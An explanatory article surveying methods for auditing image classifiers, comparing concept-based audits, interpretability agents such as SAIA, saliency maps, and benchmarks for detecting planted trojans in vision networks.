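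When the researchers weakened the planted correlations, CCE still found the concept in most of the scenarios once it appeared in roughly 20% of the training pictures. They also caused an error themselves by gradually turning pictures of Granny Smith apples grey. All the Granny Smiths in the classifier's training pictures were green, and as the test pictures lost their colour, its confidence in the correct label fell and the CCE score for "greenness" rose.

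The team built all 20 classifiers by retraining only the final layer of an existing network. This made CCE's task easier, because the planted fault had to lie between the activity that CCE alters and the output. In a network in which every layer was trained, a feature such as ink may cause the error in a much earlier layer. Altering activity near the output can show that the output depends on a certain pattern of activity, but it can't show that ink in a photograph produces that pattern.

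### What a concept direction may contain

A direction is named after the concept its example pictures were chosen to show, but it may capture more than that concept. Kim and colleagues computed a direction for "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest were all pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures. If a developer nudged a classifier towards "CEO" and its answer changed, the cause might be the clothes. Directions for related concepts, such as brown and black hair, also tend to overlap. To separate two such concepts, Kim and colleagues replaced the random counterexamples for one with pictures of the other, so that the resulting direction captures what distinguishes them.

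Abid and colleagues accepted a concept if its direction correctly sorted at least 70% of held-out pictures, where guessing would get 50%. Of their 170 concepts, 168 passed. That is a low bar, because a direction that missorts three in ten pictures hardly isolates one property. In their work on skin diseases, CCE sometimes gave "water" or "ashcan" as the explanation for an error. The researchers suspect that these directions resemble some relevant skin texture for which the library had no concept, and they say that users can easily discard such suggestions. That is true of "ashcan", but a wrong concept that sounds medical is harder to discard.

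The control classifier, which had no planted fault, gives some idea of how often this happens. CCE listed water for 66% of the bird pictures and horses for 50% of the dog pictures in the corresponding scenarios. The control results for the single scenarios average nearly 7%, somewhat more than the overall figure of 4%. The control classifier may have learned to associate birds with water, since the two appear together in many ordinary photographs. Or the direction for "water" may be partly a direction for "bird", in which case adding it would help the classifier recognise any bird. CCE gives the same output either way, so a developer needs other evidence to tell the two apart, such as pictures of the same bird with and without water.

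### An agent that makes its own test pictures

Changing the picture avoids the problem of impure directions and doesn't require access to the target's internals. The auditor does need suitable pictures, but an agent can make them. *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, a news article from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), describes MAIA, an early agent of this kind. MAIA generates hypotheses about a vision model, designs experiments to test them and refines them based on the results. In one task it found that a classifier was likely to mislabel black labradors. The article also reports that MAIA sometimes wrongly confirmed its first hypothesis and sometimes drew conclusions from too little evidence.

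*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, which builds on MAIA's design and adds a check on the agent's conclusion. The agent is the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which uses a set of tools by writing short Python programs. It tries to find which features, other than an object itself, raise or lower a target's score for that object.

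Suppose the target detects teddy bears. SAIA can look up the 15 ImageNet photographs that the target scores highest and describe what they have in common. It lists several hypotheses and tests them by generating new pictures of teddy bears or editing existing ones, for instance by replacing the background. The target scores each picture, and SAIA revises its list. In the team's example, SAIA concluded that the target gives higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings.

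MAIA would stop at this point, but SAIA goes on to a self-evaluation. A separate language model reads the conclusion and writes 20 descriptions of pictures, all with a teddy bear but only ten with an educational setting. An image generator produces the pictures and the target scores them. The agent accepts its conclusion if the average scores of the two sets differ enough. In the example they didn't, because the highest scores went to pictures of a child playing with the bear. The agent then began another round with "child interaction" as a hypothesis. Its instructions for this step attribute the rejected conclusion to "a fellow scientist", which may make the agent more likely to abandon it. Most runs ended after two to four rounds. A run of ten rounds, the maximum, cost about $3.

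### How well the agent finds planted reliances

To check SAIA's answers, the team built 130 targets, each with a known reliance. The 18 kinds of reliance included the colour or material of an object, its surroundings, and the age or gender of the person with it. The team made each target by combining an existing object detector with a second model that checks for the chosen attribute, rather than by training a new model. For example, a bird detector that "relies" on beaches returns the detector's full score for a bird on a beach and a reduced score for a bird anywhere else. The reliance is therefore known for certain, but it is also unusually easy to describe because someone defined it in words from the start. A shortcut that a network learns in training may not match any phrase as closely.

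Li and colleagues first measured how well an explanation predicts the target's behaviour. They generated ten pictures that should score high according to the explanation and ten that should score low, and counted how many scored as predicted. SAIA's explanations improved from round to round, and the final ones predicted much better than those from a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model but no self-evaluation. They also predicted better than explanations from a method that only describes the highest-scoring photographs, and better than those from the best of ten independent MAIA-style agents. The last comparison suggests that self-evaluation does more than give the agent extra attempts.

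However, this measure favors SAIA because it is almost the same test that the agent repeats until it passes. For the second measure, GPT-4 read the known true reliance and two explanations, one of them SAIA's, and picked the explanation closer to the truth. By this measure, self-evaluation helps modestly. For strong reliances, GPT-4 chose SAIA's explanation in about 60% of the comparisons with each of the three alternatives, where 50% would be a tie.

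All 130 targets in the benchmark had a planted reliance, so SAIA's false positive rate, or how often it would report a reliance in a target that has none, remains unknown. SAIA is instructed to reveal the target's biases, and if no conclusion passes its self-evaluation within ten rounds, it returns the best one it has.

A language model might also guess many of the planted reliances, such as a tie detector's preference for men, without doing any experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for agents that study the components of a neural network. When researchers judge such an agent by whether it reproduces a published finding, it may succeed from memory or by informed guessing. SAIA's benchmark partly guards against this by including reversed stereotypes, such as ties that score higher on women and aprons that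 score higher on men. SAIA's explanations predicted the behaviour of these targets less well than that of the stereotyped ones, and Li and colleagues think the language model's expectations are the likely reason. But the explanations improved with each round, so the agent was learning something from its experiments.

### When two attributes matter

The team built ten more targets that each relied on two attributes. Five of them gave a full score only if both were present (for example, a bench had to be wooden and on a beach), and SAIA identified both attributes for four of these. For the other five targets, either attribute was enough. SAIA found both attributes for only one of these and neither for three. The MAIA-style agent did not find both attributes for any of the ten.

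With only five targets in each group, the percentages are rough, but the difference has a good explanation. If a bench detector responds to either wood or a beach, it gives a wooden bench on a beach a high score. The score stays high when the agent replaces the beach with a street, because the bench is still wooden, and when it replaces only the wood with metal, because the beach is still there. An agent that changes one thing at a time would conclude that neither matters. To find both, it has to change them together and then restore each in turn. An agent can also stop after finding one attribute that passes the self-evaluation, which Li and colleagues suspect is the main problem. For the bench detector, SAIA's answer was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which is close to both attributes but mentions neither wood nor a beach.

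A real classifier that has learned two shortcuts for the same class poses the same difficulty. A melanoma classifier might respond both to ink and to the ruler that doctors place beside suspicious moles. In photographs that show both, removing only the ink might not change the prediction, and an auditor could wrongly rule out the ink as a cause.

### Reliances in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models, CLIP and a version of the object detector YOLOv8 for autonomous driving. They used CLIP as a classifier by measuring how similar a picture is to a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also reported that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and detects cyclists or motorcyclists ("bikers") best from behind or at a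 45-degree angle.

These results came from generated pictures, so the team repeated the comparison on real photographs with and without the feature. The table gives the average scores.

| Target and object | Generated, with feature | Generated, without | Real, with feature | Real, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
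| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

All five differences go in the same direction in real photographs as in generated ones. In real photographs they are smaller for CLIP, with the wine glass difference almost vanishing, and much larger for YOLOv8. The researchers selected the real photographs without editing them, so this comparison shows only an association. People on a crosswalk are often close to the car and in full view, while people elsewhere may be far away or half hidden behind parked cars, and either could lower the score by itself.

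Relying on a concept isn't always a fault, either. A classroom is reasonable evidence that the adult in the picture is a teacher, but a car that detects pedestrians less reliably away from crosswalks is dangerous. Li and colleagues leave this judgement to the people who use the target.

### What else changes in an edited picture

The earlier blue-whitish veil example showed how easily one concept can stand in for another in a classifier. Images generated at an agent's request carry a similar risk, because the generator may change more than the agent asked for. The team noticed that its image generator almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". An agent comparing people with and without ties would therefore also be comparing men with a more mixed group, unless it specified the gender.

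Edits have a related weakness, because a single edit can change two things at once. Under the instructions for SAIA's editing tool, the agent should ask it to replace something rather than remove it. If an auditor replaces purple ink with a plaster, a change in the score could come from losing the ink or from adding the plaster. To separate the two, the auditor can try several replacements and see whether the result stays the same.

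Li and colleagues ran two tests with a deliberately faulty generator. In the first, they replaced half of the agent's requests with blank ones, so that it received unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials, and either ignored the pictures or changed its approach. In the second, they used a tie detector that relies on men, and varied how often the generator drew a man when the agent asked for "a person". SAIA identified the reliance on men at every setting, from never to always. It needed more rounds when most of the people were men, as one would expect, because the agent can't discover that men raise the score until it has seen ties on someone else.

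The second test is more relevant because a consistent bias is harder to spot than a picture of the wrong thing. But the test covers only one target, and the agent's instructions list gender as a kind of bias. A bias that nobody has thought of is harder to guard against, and self-evaluation may not help. Suppose a target responds to blackboards, but the agent has concluded that it responds to classrooms. If the generator draws a blackboard in nearly every classroom, the classroom pictures will score high and the others low. The agent will then accept the wrong explanation on what looks like strong evidence, and more pictures from the same generator would only make it more confident. To find the mistake, it would need pictures of classrooms without blackboards, pictures of blackboards in other places, or real photographs.

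### Building the concepts into the target

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that must base its decision on named concepts. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. Given a photograph of a bird, its first part estimates whether each concept on a list applies, such as "black bill" or "medium size". The second part predicts the class from these estimates alone. An auditor can therefore overwrite one estimate, for example by setting "medium size" to "absent", and see the new prediction. The other estimates stay the same, whereas editing the picture could change them too.

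The separation works only if the second part receives no extra information. If it gets probabilities such as 0.62, the exact value may reveal other properties of the picture, which the second part can learn to use. Konforti and colleagues therefore rounded each estimate to yes or no.

Their method, CB-SLICE, finds error slices in a target of this kind. It first looks for the concepts that have the most influence on the misclassified pictures. For a concept to which the target gives the probability c, the intervention score is

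(1 − c) × D(prediction if absent, prediction now) + c × D(prediction if present, prediction now).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The score is the average change in the prediction from setting the concept to "absent" or "present", weighted by the probability the target assigns to each. For each class, CB-SLICE averages this score over all the errors and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts.

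CB-SLICE then groups the errors by the target's estimates for these concepts. It favours groups whose members share both the true concepts and the estimated ones, so that each group reflects one kind of concept error. To describe a group, it overwrites each concept in turn and measures how much this changes the probability that a picture belongs to the group. The concepts with the largest effect become the group's keywords, and the method reports whether the target estimated each one correctly.

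This last detail separates two kinds of error. In one test, the target had to add pairs of handwritten digits. In one group of errors, it read the right-hand 3 as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6, so the first part of the model was at fault. In another group, it read both digits correctly as 1 but still got the sum wrong. The training set contained few such pairs except ones with red digits, so the second part had few examples to learn from. An outside auditor that sees only the wrong sums can't distinguish these two cases.

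### What CB-SLICE found

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with other methods on four datasets, each with two known error slices. Waterbirds shows birds against land or water, with most landbirds on land. In CelebA, the target model classifies faces as men's or women's. MetaShift contains mostly indoor cats and outdoor dogs, and MNIST-Sum contains pairs of digits. The table gives precision at 10 for bottleneck models whose two parts were trained together.

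| | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When the researchers trained the two parts one after the other, CB-SLICE again led on three datasets and tied with an older method, GEORGE, on MetaShift. The comparison somewhat favours CB-SLICE because precision at 10 uses only the group that best matches each known slice, so a method that forms more groups has more chances of a good match. On Waterbirds, CB-SLICE formed ten groups and Domino formed four. For most of the known slices, the concept list also included the property that defined the slice, such as "red" or the type of background.

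In one group from Waterbirds, the target had mistaken landbirds for waterbirds. The water behind them couldn't be the only cause, because the target classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. CB-SLICE's keywords for the group included "medium size", which the target had estimated wrongly. In this dataset, about 94% of medium-sized birds are waterbirds, and all medium-sized birds on a lake are. A landbird that looks medium-sized in front of a lake therefore fits the pattern of a waterbird almost perfectly.

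The evidence for this explanation is better than a count of tags, but still indirect. The keywords are the concepts that hold the group together, which aren't necessarily the ones that caused the wrong label. The intervention score measures how much the prediction changes, not whether it becomes correct. It also gives little weight to confident mistakes. If the target assigns a 99% probability to a small bird being medium-sized, the formula gives the effect of correcting this a weight of only 1%. The most convincing test would be to correct the misjudged concepts in a group and count how many predictions become right. Bottleneck models make this easy, but Konforti and colleagues do not report such a count.

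### The price of a built-in explanation

CB-SLICE can't audit an ordinary classifier. To use it, a developer must build a bottleneck model for the same task, and the two models may not fail in the same way. In the researchers' tests, bottleneck models did about as well as ordinary networks on the common groups and mostly worse on the groups that were already weak. An ordinary network classified 75% of waterbirds on land correctly, compared with 64% for a bottleneck model with jointly trained parts and 48% for one trained in two steps. For dogs indoors, the figures were 76%, 42% and 48%. If the bottleneck model is only a stand-in, its explanations are faithful to the stand-in, but the objection about disconnected explanations still applies to the classifier people use. Konforti and colleagues note that the performance gap is narrowing and that others have built bottlenecks on top of existing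 networks.

The list of concepts also limits how good the explanation can be, as with any fixed vocabulary. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that missing or wrongly labelled concepts may weaken their method.

A concept's name also does not guarantee its content. The first part of the model is trained to reproduce the concept labels, and it may do so by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept, as the veil classifier did with blood vessels. People labelled the bird parts for Waterbirds, but CLIP supplied the labels for MetaShift, so the meaning of those concepts still depended on an outside model. *AnyBottle* (2026) also relies on an outside model, using a MAIA agent to name the concepts in a bottleneck model. The agent looks at the pictures that activate a concept most strongly, generates and edits others, and has to settle on a name after 25 rounds. The name's accuracy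 depends on the same kind of test pictures that can mislead an agent when it audits a target from outside.

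## Do concept audits expose faults better than saliency maps?

The audits covered so far describe faults in words. A saliency map only highlights pixels, and a person has to work out what they mean. Since 2018, researchers have planted faults in image classifiers to test whether saliency maps reveal them, and some of these tests also included concept methods.

### Computing a saliency map

The simplest map uses the gradient, which TCAV also uses, though in a layer inside the target. Let F(x) be the score that the target gives to one class, such as "melanoma", for picture x. The map assigns to pixel i the value

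|∂F/∂xᵢ|,

the rate at which the score changes as that pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a computer can obtain the gradient for all of them in one backward pass through the network.

These maps tend to look speckled, because the gradient of a large network can differ a lot between two nearly identical pictures. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to the picture N times and averaging the results:

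(1/N) × Σ ∇F(x + noise).

Integrated Gradients solves a different problem. Suppose the melanoma score rises from 0 to 1 as an ink mark gets darker, but reaches its maximum when the ink is only half as dark as it can be. In a photograph with very dark ink, the gradient is zero, because slightly more or less ink changes nothing. The simple map then leaves the ink blank, although the ink produced the whole score. Integrated Gradients starts from a neutral baseline picture x₀, moves gradually to the real one, and averages the gradient along the way:

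(x − x₀) × ∫₀¹ ∇F(x₀ + α(x − x₀)) dα.

If the baseline has no ink and darkness runs from 0 to 1, the gradient is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is 1, so the ink gets credit for the full score. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. Many people use a black image, which means a black pixel always gets zero credit, however much it influenced the prediction, because x − x₀ is zero there.

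Grad-CAM gives coarser maps. The last convolutional layer of an image network contains many small grids, each recording where one pattern appears in the picture. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly it raises the class score and adds the grids together, so the map highlights a few patches rather than scattered pixels.

### Who can compute one

Gradient-based saliency methods need the target model's weights, so a hospital that buys a classifier and sees only its outputs can't use them. Occlusion, an older method, needs only the outputs. It covers one part of the image at a time and records how far the score drops.

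Concept methods also differ in how much access they need. TCAV and CCE need the target model's internals, while Domino, HiBug and SAIA can work from inputs and outputs. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) needs neither internals nor test pictures. A language model writes a short description, an image generator turns it into a picture, and the target returns its probability for the chosen class. A program then gives the language model plain instructions based on whether the probability is rising and how far it still has to rise, and the language model revises the description. After many rounds, the words that went with high probabilities describe what the target associates with the class.

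### What heatmaps do well

A saliency map doesn't require a predefined list of concepts, so if a classifier responds to a scratch on the camera lens, the map can mark the scratch even if nobody thought to list it. The map also comes from the classifier's own calculations, unlike a phrase supplied by CLIP.

A planted fault in a fixed place is the easiest kind for a saliency map to expose. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier that learned to label a picture an automobile if it had a white square in the corner. On pictures with the square, the brightest point of the saliency map fell on it 96% of the time for the plain gradient and 100% for Grad-CAM. On pictures without the square, the brightest point was still in that corner 56% of the time for the plain gradient and 92% for Grad-CAM. A reader would see a highlighted area of empty background and have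 to guess what was missing. Often there is no such hint. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch and mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM could not reveal the reason, because the patch was not in the picture.

Heatmaps can also help people predict what a classifier will do. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) showed 1,150 people pictures with a classifier's predictions. Most groups also saw heatmaps. The participants then predicted the classifier's answers for new pictures without heatmaps. One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. By the third session, people who had seen no heatmaps predicted 62.9% of its answers correctly, compared with 84.1% for people who had seen Grad-CAM maps.

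The gains were smaller for a classifier of leaves. None of the six kinds of heatmap helped overall on the remaining task, which came closest to ordinary debugging because it used ImageNet pictures, half of which the classifier had got wrong. No method was best on every task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes in its account of these experiments that the plain gradient map was among the worst for wolves and the best for leaves.

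Colin and colleagues also looked for a way to predict when a map would help people. Researchers usually judge maps by their faithfulness, or how well the highlighted pixels match those that affect the target's output, but faithfulness did not predict whether a map helped. Maps tended to fail when it was hard to tell what in the highlighted area mattered.

### Does the map depend on the model?

Most photographs have their subject near the middle, so a saliency map that only traces the subject's outline will look sensible for almost any classifier. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two sanity checks for these maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, and separately trained a network on shuffled labels. Both changes remove what the original network had learned about the classes, so the map should change too.

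Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's upper layers were randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, hardly changed. They were sharp and attractive, but a developer could learn little from them about the target.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) confirmed this weakness in more methods and tested other kinds of fault. In one test, they trained a classifier of birds and dogs after flipping 10% of the labels. For each mislabelled picture, they compared the classifier's saliency map with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so nobody could find the mislabelled pictures by looking at their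 maps.

The maps did better with a spurious background. The team placed all the training birds against the sky and all the dogs in a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier got 97% of pictures right when they showed only sky or bamboo. The researchers compared its maps with a reference map that put all the importance on the background, distributed as it was when the classifier saw the background alone. The similarity was at least 0.78 for all 15 methods.

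However, people did not always draw the right conclusion from such maps. The team asked 54 participants to act as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one. For a sound classifier, the median rating was 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a classifier that relied on the background, the medians were 2, 2 and 3, respectively. Most participants noticed that the map did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the classifier anyway. They rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

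### When nobody mentions the fault

Those background maps were easy to read because the fault filled most of the picture. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help a developer who doesn't know what to look for. They planted three signals in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, and a slightly blurred background. Each signal appeared with only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the model had to estimate bone age, and the tag appeared only on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

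The researchers confirmed that each fault was present by adding the signal to pictures that the target model had assigned to other classes and measuring the share it then assigned to the linked class. They called a model faulty if this share was above 85%, and sound if it was below 10% for every signal and class.

They then compared saliency maps in three ways. The first column of the table gives the similarity between the faulty model's map and an ideal map that marks only the tag, so higher is better. The other two columns give the similarity between the faulty model's maps and the sound model's, on X-rays with and without the tag. Lower is better in these columns, because similar maps don't help a user tell the two models apart.

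| Hand X-rays, hospital tag | Match with ideal map | Faulty and sound model, with tag | Faulty and sound model, without tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when it was present. But they also tended to highlight it for the sound model, which did not use it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the target relies on the tag. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the tag most clearly but was also the most prone to these false alarms, as expected, since it traces outlines regardless of what the network has learned.

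The last column is harder to interpret. By the paper's rule of thumb, 0.35 to 0.39 is a weak similarity, so most of the faulty model's maps did differ from the sound model's. But a developer has only one model and nothing to compare it with. When the tag isn't in the picture, the map looks like any other pattern of warm spots on a hand. When the signal was the blur, all the methods were unreliable even on images that contained it.

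The team also tested TCAV. Given the concept "tag" or "stripes", TCAV showed that the faulty model relied on it, and it gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. It could not reliably detect the blur, even when given that concept. When it was given only medical concepts, the scores for the faulty and sound models were statistically indistinguishable. These failures count against early concept methods as much as against heatmaps.

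In the last part of the study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale of 1 to 5. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw TCAV scores or the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The researchers told only half the groups that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal. The table gives the median ratings for the faulty models, where lower is better.

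| | Not told of the signal | Told of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people who had not been warned. The explanations had some effect, since the median rating was 3 rather than 4 and the researchers mark these results as statistically significant. But 3 is the midpoint of the scale, far from a rejection of the model. Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV scores rejected faulty models, and only if the signal was visible. The study predates agents that propose their own concepts, so it doesn't show whether those agents would do better.

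### Comparing a suspect with sound models

If the problem is that a developer has nothing to compare a map with, a set of sound models might help. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, trained 12 ordinary networks that differed only in their random starting point, and collected 24 others with something unusual about them. For each suspect network they calculated

anomaly score = average distance from the sound models' maps / average distance among the sound models' maps.

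The test covered four kinds of saliency map and a method that draws a caricature of what a layer responds to. A network counted as detected if its score, averaged over 50 ordinary pictures, was higher than the scores of all 12 sound networks.

The saliency maps exposed nearly all the networks with low overall accuracy, but a developer would have noticed the low accuracy without them. Results were mixed for subtler faults. Four networks had learned from pictures with the number of the correct class printed in a corner. Integrated Gradients detected all four and Grad-CAM detected one. Six networks had a backdoor, a planted fault that makes the network fail when a particular pattern of pixels appears. Integrated Gradients detected one of these and Grad-CAM detected three. No method detected any of the three networks that had never seen a picture from one of the classes, such as backpacks. These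 networks got every picture from the missing class wrong, so counting the errors in each class would have exposed them.

Denain and Steinhardt then added pictures that trigger each fault and checked whether the maps of these pictures looked more abnormal than those of other pictures. For the backdoors, all four kinds of saliency map separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUC between 0.94 and 1. Even Integrated Gradients, which had missed five of the six backdoors, could pick out the affected pictures when some were included, but in practice the developer doesn't have those pictures.

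### Heatmaps against an edge detector

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark of 12 trojans, planted faults that make a network give a fixed wrong answer in response to a certain trigger. Four triggers were small images pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, and a photograph redrawn in that texture made the network answer "ice cream". The other four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which made it answer "cicada".

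The team gave saliency maps a generous test, in which every picture already contained the trigger. They used only the pasted images, because these have a definite outline, and applied 16 saliency methods to 100 pictures in each of two networks. They then correlated each map's values with the trigger's true position. Their baseline was a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network.

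Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including the plain gradient, were modestly better on average, and the remaining ten were not. The methods are more useful than this result suggests. Denain and Steinhardt point out that most of them located the trigger approximately. A map that marks only the smiley's mouth gets a low correlation but would still lead a developer to the smiley. Still, the comparison shows that much of what a heatmap seems to show about a model can come from the picture alone.

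Casper and colleagues argue that the larger weakness is the need for pictures that contain the trigger, since a developer who has them could simply look at what the network gets wrong. They therefore tested methods that create suspicious images from scratch. One method adjusts the internal activity of an image generator until it produces a patch that, when pasted into random photographs, makes the network classify them as "cicada". If the patch looks like a fork, a person can guess that a fork is the trigger.

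The team tested seven existing methods of this kind and two new ones. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, people chose the right trigger 49% of the time. No method helped them identify the styles. People did best overall when they saw the images from all nine methods, but the advantage was not statistically significant.

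The researchers also tested CLIP in place of the human judges, and it did worse. One of their new methods, SNAFUE, finds real photographs that have the same effect as the artificial patches. In a small trial, an image-text model captioned these photographs and ChatGPT summarised the captions. The summary was right when the photographs showed cats or children. When the photographs had only stripes in common, ChatGPT reported no common theme, although a person could see one.

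### Guessing a secret trigger

The benchmark also contained four secret trojans. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of inviting other teams to find them. An everyday object triggered each trojan. The network labelled images with a spoon as "lawn mower", with a carrot as "drum", with a chair as "coho salmon" and with a potted plant as "punching bag". The table lists the guesses from the five entries.

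| Method | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |

Some of the wrong guesses are informative. Boxing gloves have an obvious connection with punching bags, and a barrel looks rather like a drum. The method had probably found a sensible association the network had learned with the class, which hid the planted link.

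RFLA-Gen2, which improves on one of the earlier image-generating methods, found all four triggers and set a record with human judges on the original 12 trojans. The only other method to find all four, TextCAVs, is a concept audit. Its developer, Angus Nicolson, trained a simple conversion from CLIP's vectors to the activity in a layer of the target network. This conversion can turn any phrase into a concept direction without example pictures, and the rest works as in TCAV. A language model supplied a long list of words related to the ImageNet classes, and Nicolson ranked the words by how much more the trojaned network responded to them than an ordinary ImageNet network did.

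Comparison with that ordinary network made the task much easier, because nearly everything it associates with drums cancels out and the carrot moves to the top of the list. A developer who trained a classifier on contaminated data usually has no clean version to compare it with. Casper and colleagues also warn that networks tend to learn trojans more strongly than the associations that cause ordinary failures, so finding trojans may be much easier than real debugging.

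### Same pixels, different evidence

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested saliency maps and a language-based auditor on the same faults and compared how many each exposed. The argument for language-based audits over saliency maps therefore rests mostly on cases where a map cannot distinguish two explanations even in principle.

Telling colour from shape is the clearest example of what a saliency map can miss, as with the bird heatmaps described earlier. In *Caption-Driven Explainability*, Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on handwritten digits in which every 5 was red and every 8 was green. A heatmap would highlight the digit whether the classifier used its colour or its shape. The team found parts of the classifier that behaved like parts of CLIP's image network, transplanted them into CLIP, and compared how well the altered CLIP matched pictures with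 captions about colour and captions about shape. Colour captions matched better at first, but shape captions did after the team retrained the classifier on grey digits. The team calls its method superior to saliency maps in such cases but reports no experiment with them.

*TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts saliency maps and concepts side by side. It starts from the grids that Grad-CAM adds up. For each grid, it collects the training pictures that activate it most and least, encodes them with CLIP, and finds the direction in CLIP's vector space that best separates the two groups. It adds up these directions using Grad-CAM's weights and looks for the phrases closest to the sum. The heatmap shows the location, and the phrases describe what the target probably detects there.

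The researchers trained two classifiers on computer-generated pictures of red and blue cubes and balls, one to recognise shape and the other colour. In their example pictures, the two classifiers' heatmaps were nearly identical, but TextCAM produced the word "cube" for one and "blue" for the other. Its top word was correct for all 100 test pictures with each classifier, though this was a modest test because it had only six words to choose from. In another experiment, the researchers took a shape classifier that relied partly on colour and switched off the part of its internal activity most closely tied to colour. TextCAM's words shifted from colour towards shape, while the heatmaps stayed in the same place.

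*CRAFT* shows which concepts affect a prediction and where they appear in the picture, without using a language model. It cuts pictures of one predicted class into crops, records the target model's internal activity for each, and breaks this activity down into a small number of recurring patterns. It then measures how much each pattern affects the prediction and draws a separate heatmap for it. In one example, a classifier had mistaken an astronaut on the moon for a shovel, and an ordinary heatmap did not explain why. *CRAFT* found two patterns, which its developers interpreted as "dirt" and "ski pants". The classifier probably associated these with shovels because many training pictures of shovels show people clearing snow. *CRAFT* helped people significantly more than heatmaps did in two of the three tasks designed by Colin and colleagues.

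Newer hybrids mostly report measures of faithfulness. *ConEx* (2026) adds concepts to existing saliency methods. One common measure removes the most important pixels first and records how much of the class score remains, so lower is better. Adding concepts to Grad-CAM clearly improved this figure, from 12.7 to 8.9, but faithfulness did not predict whether a map would help people. *ConEx* also gets its concepts from a language model, and warns that the model's social biases may end up in the explanations.

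*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) presents a "semantic heatmap", a grid with concepts along both sides. Each cell gives the share of pictures for which the target's inner activity is closer to one concept than to the other. For pictures of trucks, the activity should nearly always be closer to "metallic" than to "ears". A developer can subtract the grid for misclassified trucks from the grid for correctly classified ones to see which comparisons go wrong. The grid summarises many errors at once, but it is a hybrid of concept audit and saliency map in name only, because it contains no information about where anything is in a picture.

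### Choosing by task

The tests disagree partly because they judge heatmaps by different standards. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that researchers have never agreed on what saliency maps are for. A map that shows why a model chose "husky" may not show why it chose "husky" over "Shih-tzu", and a developer investigating an error usually needs the second kind of explanation.

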